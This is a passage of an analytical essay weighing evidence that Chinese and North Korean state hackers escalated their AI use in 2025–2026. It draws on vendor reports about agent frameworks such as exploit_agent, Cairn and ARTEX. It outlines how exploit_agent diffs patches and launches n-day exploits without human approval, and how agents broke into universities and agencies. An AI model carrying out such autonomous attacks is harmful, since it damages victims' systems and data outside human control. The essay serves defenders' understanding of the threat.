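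Read in order, these statements may overstate how fast the activity escalated, because they describe different things. The February statement is about how AI affects what state hackers can do. "Industrial-scale" describes how much criminals and spies use AI, and GTIG applies the phrase again in May to how hackers obtain access to models. APT45's prompts and UNC5673's relays are reasonable examples of large-scale use, but they don't show that either group could do anything new. The May report doesn't revisit February's judgement on state hackers.

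The September and November statements are easier to compare because both are about autonomy. But GTIG doesn't attribute the November case to China or North Korea. The same is true of the other "first" it announced in 2026, the zero-day that criminals developed with AI, so neither is direct evidence of escalation by the two states.

Amazon's case is more relevant, and it began on the day GTIG published its September statement. Cairn's agents attacked East Asian universities for about 48 hours and broke in through a medical imaging program, which Kovacs's *Amazon* (2026) identifies as MONAI Label. The operator wrote in Simplified Chinese and had set the server to Chinese time (Greig, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, 2026). Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day but only moderate confidence in the link to China (Bot Mutiny, *Amazon*,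 2026).

### exploit_agent

GTIG found exploit_agent on a staging server (a machine where hackers keep their tools) that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The framework connects several language models, some commercial and some running locally. It monitors popular web applications for patches. When one appears, it compares the old code with the new, identifies the flaw the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and launches it.

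If Papershelf's patch only adds a check to the preview page that the visitor is allowed to read the document, anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what was missing. The framework could then write an exploit and try it on offices that have not installed the patch, perhaps before their administrators have read the announcement. People have compared patches this way for many years, but now the framework can go on to the next step without anyone's approval.

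GTIG calls this automated vulnerability discovery. The term slightly overstates what exploit_agent does, because the software's makers have already found the flaw and shown where it was. exploit_agent therefore produces n-day attacks. It resembles APT45's work on known CVEs, but it also attacks real systems by itself.

The server also held stolen data and scripts for use after a break-in. Some scripts guessed passwords, and others installed web shells or removed those left by rival hackers. The victim data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian. One comment described the language model keys as intended for an exploit_agent "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system.

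Russian comments are weak evidence of who the operator was, since people in many countries speak Russian and a hacker can plant such comments. The comments give no reason to suspect China or North Korea.

It is also unclear how well the framework worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google has not said how many victims there were or established that an exploit written by the framework led to the theft. The operator could have stolen the data by guessing passwords. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior GTIG analyst, still considers the case a significant escalation from May, when a model helped criminals find a flaw and write an exploit. She said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that exploit_agent also automated the attack itself.

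Another campaign provides better evidence that AI can make n-day attacks succeed in large numbers. An attacker used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. NDTV reports that the security company GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 organisations. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in just under four hours and, once the main campaign began, compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds. NDTV does not connect this attacker with a state either.

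### Did Chinese and North Korean activity escalate?

The number of groups using AI is a poor guide to how far the activity escalated. Google had already counted more than 20 Chinese and nine North Korean groups among Gemini's users in January 2025, and its May 2026 report gives selected cases instead of a new total. The number of groups known to use agents grew during the autumn, when Microsoft and CrowdStrike reported that several had adopted ARTEX. CrowdStrike had not previously seen one of them, a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda, use AI tools. There are too few public cases to show similar growth among groups that search for unknown flaws.

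The evidence on volume is stronger. These three campaigns used agents and had suspected links to the Chinese state:

| Campaign | Period | Organisations targeted | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, using Claude Code | September 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| CL-STA-1238, using Cairn | August and September 2026 | At least 19 | 10 |
| Vapor Panda, using ARTEX | October 2026 | More than 200 | 9 |

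Unit 42 studied 25 Cairn operations by an operator, or small team, that it labels CL-STA-1238. GTG-1002 had attacked more organisations a year earlier, but probably with more people. Vapor Panda reached its total in 11 days, according to Help Net Security. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside a victim's network in fewer than one case in twenty. This may be an undercount, and a low rate can still suit the attackers. Vanderlee expects automated campaigns to make up for any fall in their success rate by reaching more targets.

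The agents' autonomy also increased, though unevenly. In GTG-1002's campaign, a person approved the step from testing to attack. The agents in Amazon's case took that step alone, and Help Net Security reports that the operator intervened in only one session, after the agents had broken in. Vapor Panda's operator gave instructions at decision points and supplied material, including authentication keys that someone had exported from a Greek government mail server in 2022. One of CL-STA-1238's jobs likewise started with group passwords for the target's VPN, and stolen credentials like these may make an agent appear more capable than it is.

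The harm to victims is serious. CL-STA-1238's agents logged access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union, and at an industry standards body they overwrote a document that was out for a vote. On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to breach several government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denies the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The extent of the breaches is unclear. ARTEX mostly floods its targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*.

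The change is much smaller when measured by newly discovered flaws. Anthropic reported several from GTG-10007, whose sponsor is unknown, and Amazon reported one that agents used on a victim. That is more than anyone had published about Chinese hackers a year earlier, but these are few cases from which to infer a trend. Chinese groups clearly escalated their use of agents against familiar weaknesses in the second half of 2026. The public evidence is too limited to say the same about North Korea's vulnerability work.

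### Exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 2026

GTIG also publishes totals for all attackers. It defines a zero-day as a vulnerability exploited before a patch was public. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023.

Analysts attributed at least 10 of the 90 zero-days, or 11%, to Chinese groups. That was double the five in 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023. Chinese groups used more zero-days than any other country's spies, though commercial spyware companies and their customers used more than all traditional state espionage groups combined. Analysts could attribute fewer than half of the 90 to anyone, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, so the true Chinese and North Korean shares may be considerably higher.

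Google Threat Intelligence Group published newer figures on 30 September in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

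GTIG's November report summarised this by saying that disclosures and exploits had nearly doubled between January and August. Disclosures in fact slightly more than doubled. For exploitation, the published averages compare 2026 with the previous year, and they rose by about 70%:

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
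| Remainder, mostly n-days | 2.5 | 7 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, so it is reliable only if GTIG counted both totals the same way. If it did, n-days account for more than half of the increase, which matches GTIG's interpretation.

The average for zero-days also depends heavily on August, which had 22. An average of 11 over eight months makes about 88, so the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only slightly more than in 2025. August may be the start of a real rise or just a bad month.

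### Why the totals can't show what AI caused

When a vulnerability enters these statistics, analysts know which product it affects and roughly when someone exploited it. They often don't know who the attacker was, and they seldom know how the attacker found the flaw. The totals therefore wouldn't distinguish a flaw that a Chinese group found with a language model from one that it bought or found by reading the code.

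Even a large effect from AI could be invisible in the worldwide count of zero-days. If AI had let Chinese groups double their zero-days from 10 a year to 20, this would have added less than one a month to a worldwide average of eight. The count for August alone was 14 above that average.

Several other factors can affect the figures. GTIG warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that a single busy campaign, or the timing of a company's patches, can noticeably change a monthly count, because only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 were known to have been exploited. Charrier and colleagues add that attacks on phones increasingly combine three or more flaws, so one attack can count as several zero-days. Automatic numbering also inflates disclosures. According to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte*,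 the Linux kernel received about 5,000 CVE numbers in the period Google studied, and Google saw none of them exploited as zero-days.

AI could also increase n-day attacks even if hackers don't use it. Defenders now find many flaws with AI, and attackers can try each published flaw on unpatched systems. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of hackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* reports that Google considers such exploitation an early indicator and does not yet call it a trend.

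GTIG says only that "it is possible" hackers find AI more useful for turning patches and PoCs into n-day attacks than for discovering zero-days, as quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible*. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that AI may not yet be mature enough to find important zero-days widely, or that hackers may be finding them unnoticed, though he thinks the second explanation is less likely.

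The first explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos found flaws in every major operating system. A simpler explanation may be that many victims patch slowly, so hackers with a good model have little need to look for new flaws.

### Objections to the evidence

Much of Google's evidence concerns attempts, and AI-assisted attempts often fail. Unit 42 reported that when a Chinese-speaking hacker had DeepSeek run attacks in May, the model found 84 Langflow servers online but concluded that it could probably exploit none of them. A log of the hacker's prompts would still have looked alarming. But the later cases with Cairn and ARTEX include confirmed break-ins, so there is now much less reason to doubt the threat from agents in general than from UNC2814's router research or APT45's arsenal.

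Google also benefits commercially when people worry about AI-enabled attacks. On the day it released its November findings, it also published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes Google AI Threat Defense. Agreement from Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks is weaker support than it might be, because they sell security products too.

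However, several of these companies have also published conclusions that they would probably have left out if they wanted only to frighten customers. Unit 42 found that AI had not made the attacks more complex. The security company Kaspersky studied Chinese-speaking hackers who used an agent framework against schools and universities, and concluded that AI in attacks "does not yet present fundamentally new challenges for detection".

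Outsiders still have to take the attributions from Google and Anthropic largely on trust. The cases from exposed servers are somewhat easier to check, because investigators could read the hackers' own instructions, and Unit 42 published two internet addresses that other companies can look for in their records. But hackers who leave a server open are careless, and the most capable groups may work differently.

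Better detection can also make activity appear to grow. In February GTIG wrote that its understanding of how Gemini misuse led to real operations had improved during the previous quarter, so it might have reported more cases even if the hackers had changed nothing. Something similar may have happened with Cairn. Amazon was the fourth security company to document attacks using it in about two months, and once the first had described the tool, the others knew what to look for.

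This can't explain everything. A Chinese engineer released ARTEX only in the summer of 2026, so attacks with it could not have gone unnoticed for a year. CrowdStrike dated Vapor Panda's first use to 17 October. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Google can't see what hackers ask models they run themselves. Dakota Cary, a consultant at SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that China's open-weight models run "well beyond anyone's oversight".

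Google published its findings despite these weaknesses, without waiting for proof of harm. GTIG explained in its February report that it publishes early indicators so that defenders can prepare for the next phase. This is a good reason when preparation takes longer than an attack. A hospital may need months to replace an old router or arrange faster patching, while hackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw in four days. Waiting might also never produce proof of AI's role.

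Early warnings also have drawbacks. They take up security teams' limited time, and hackers read Google's reports too, so a published case may lead them to change accounts or copy a useful tool. GTIG could help security teams use their time better by stating more often whether it had looked for a resulting attack and found none. In the UNC2814 case, TP-Link's customers would learn considerably more from such a statement than from the prompt.
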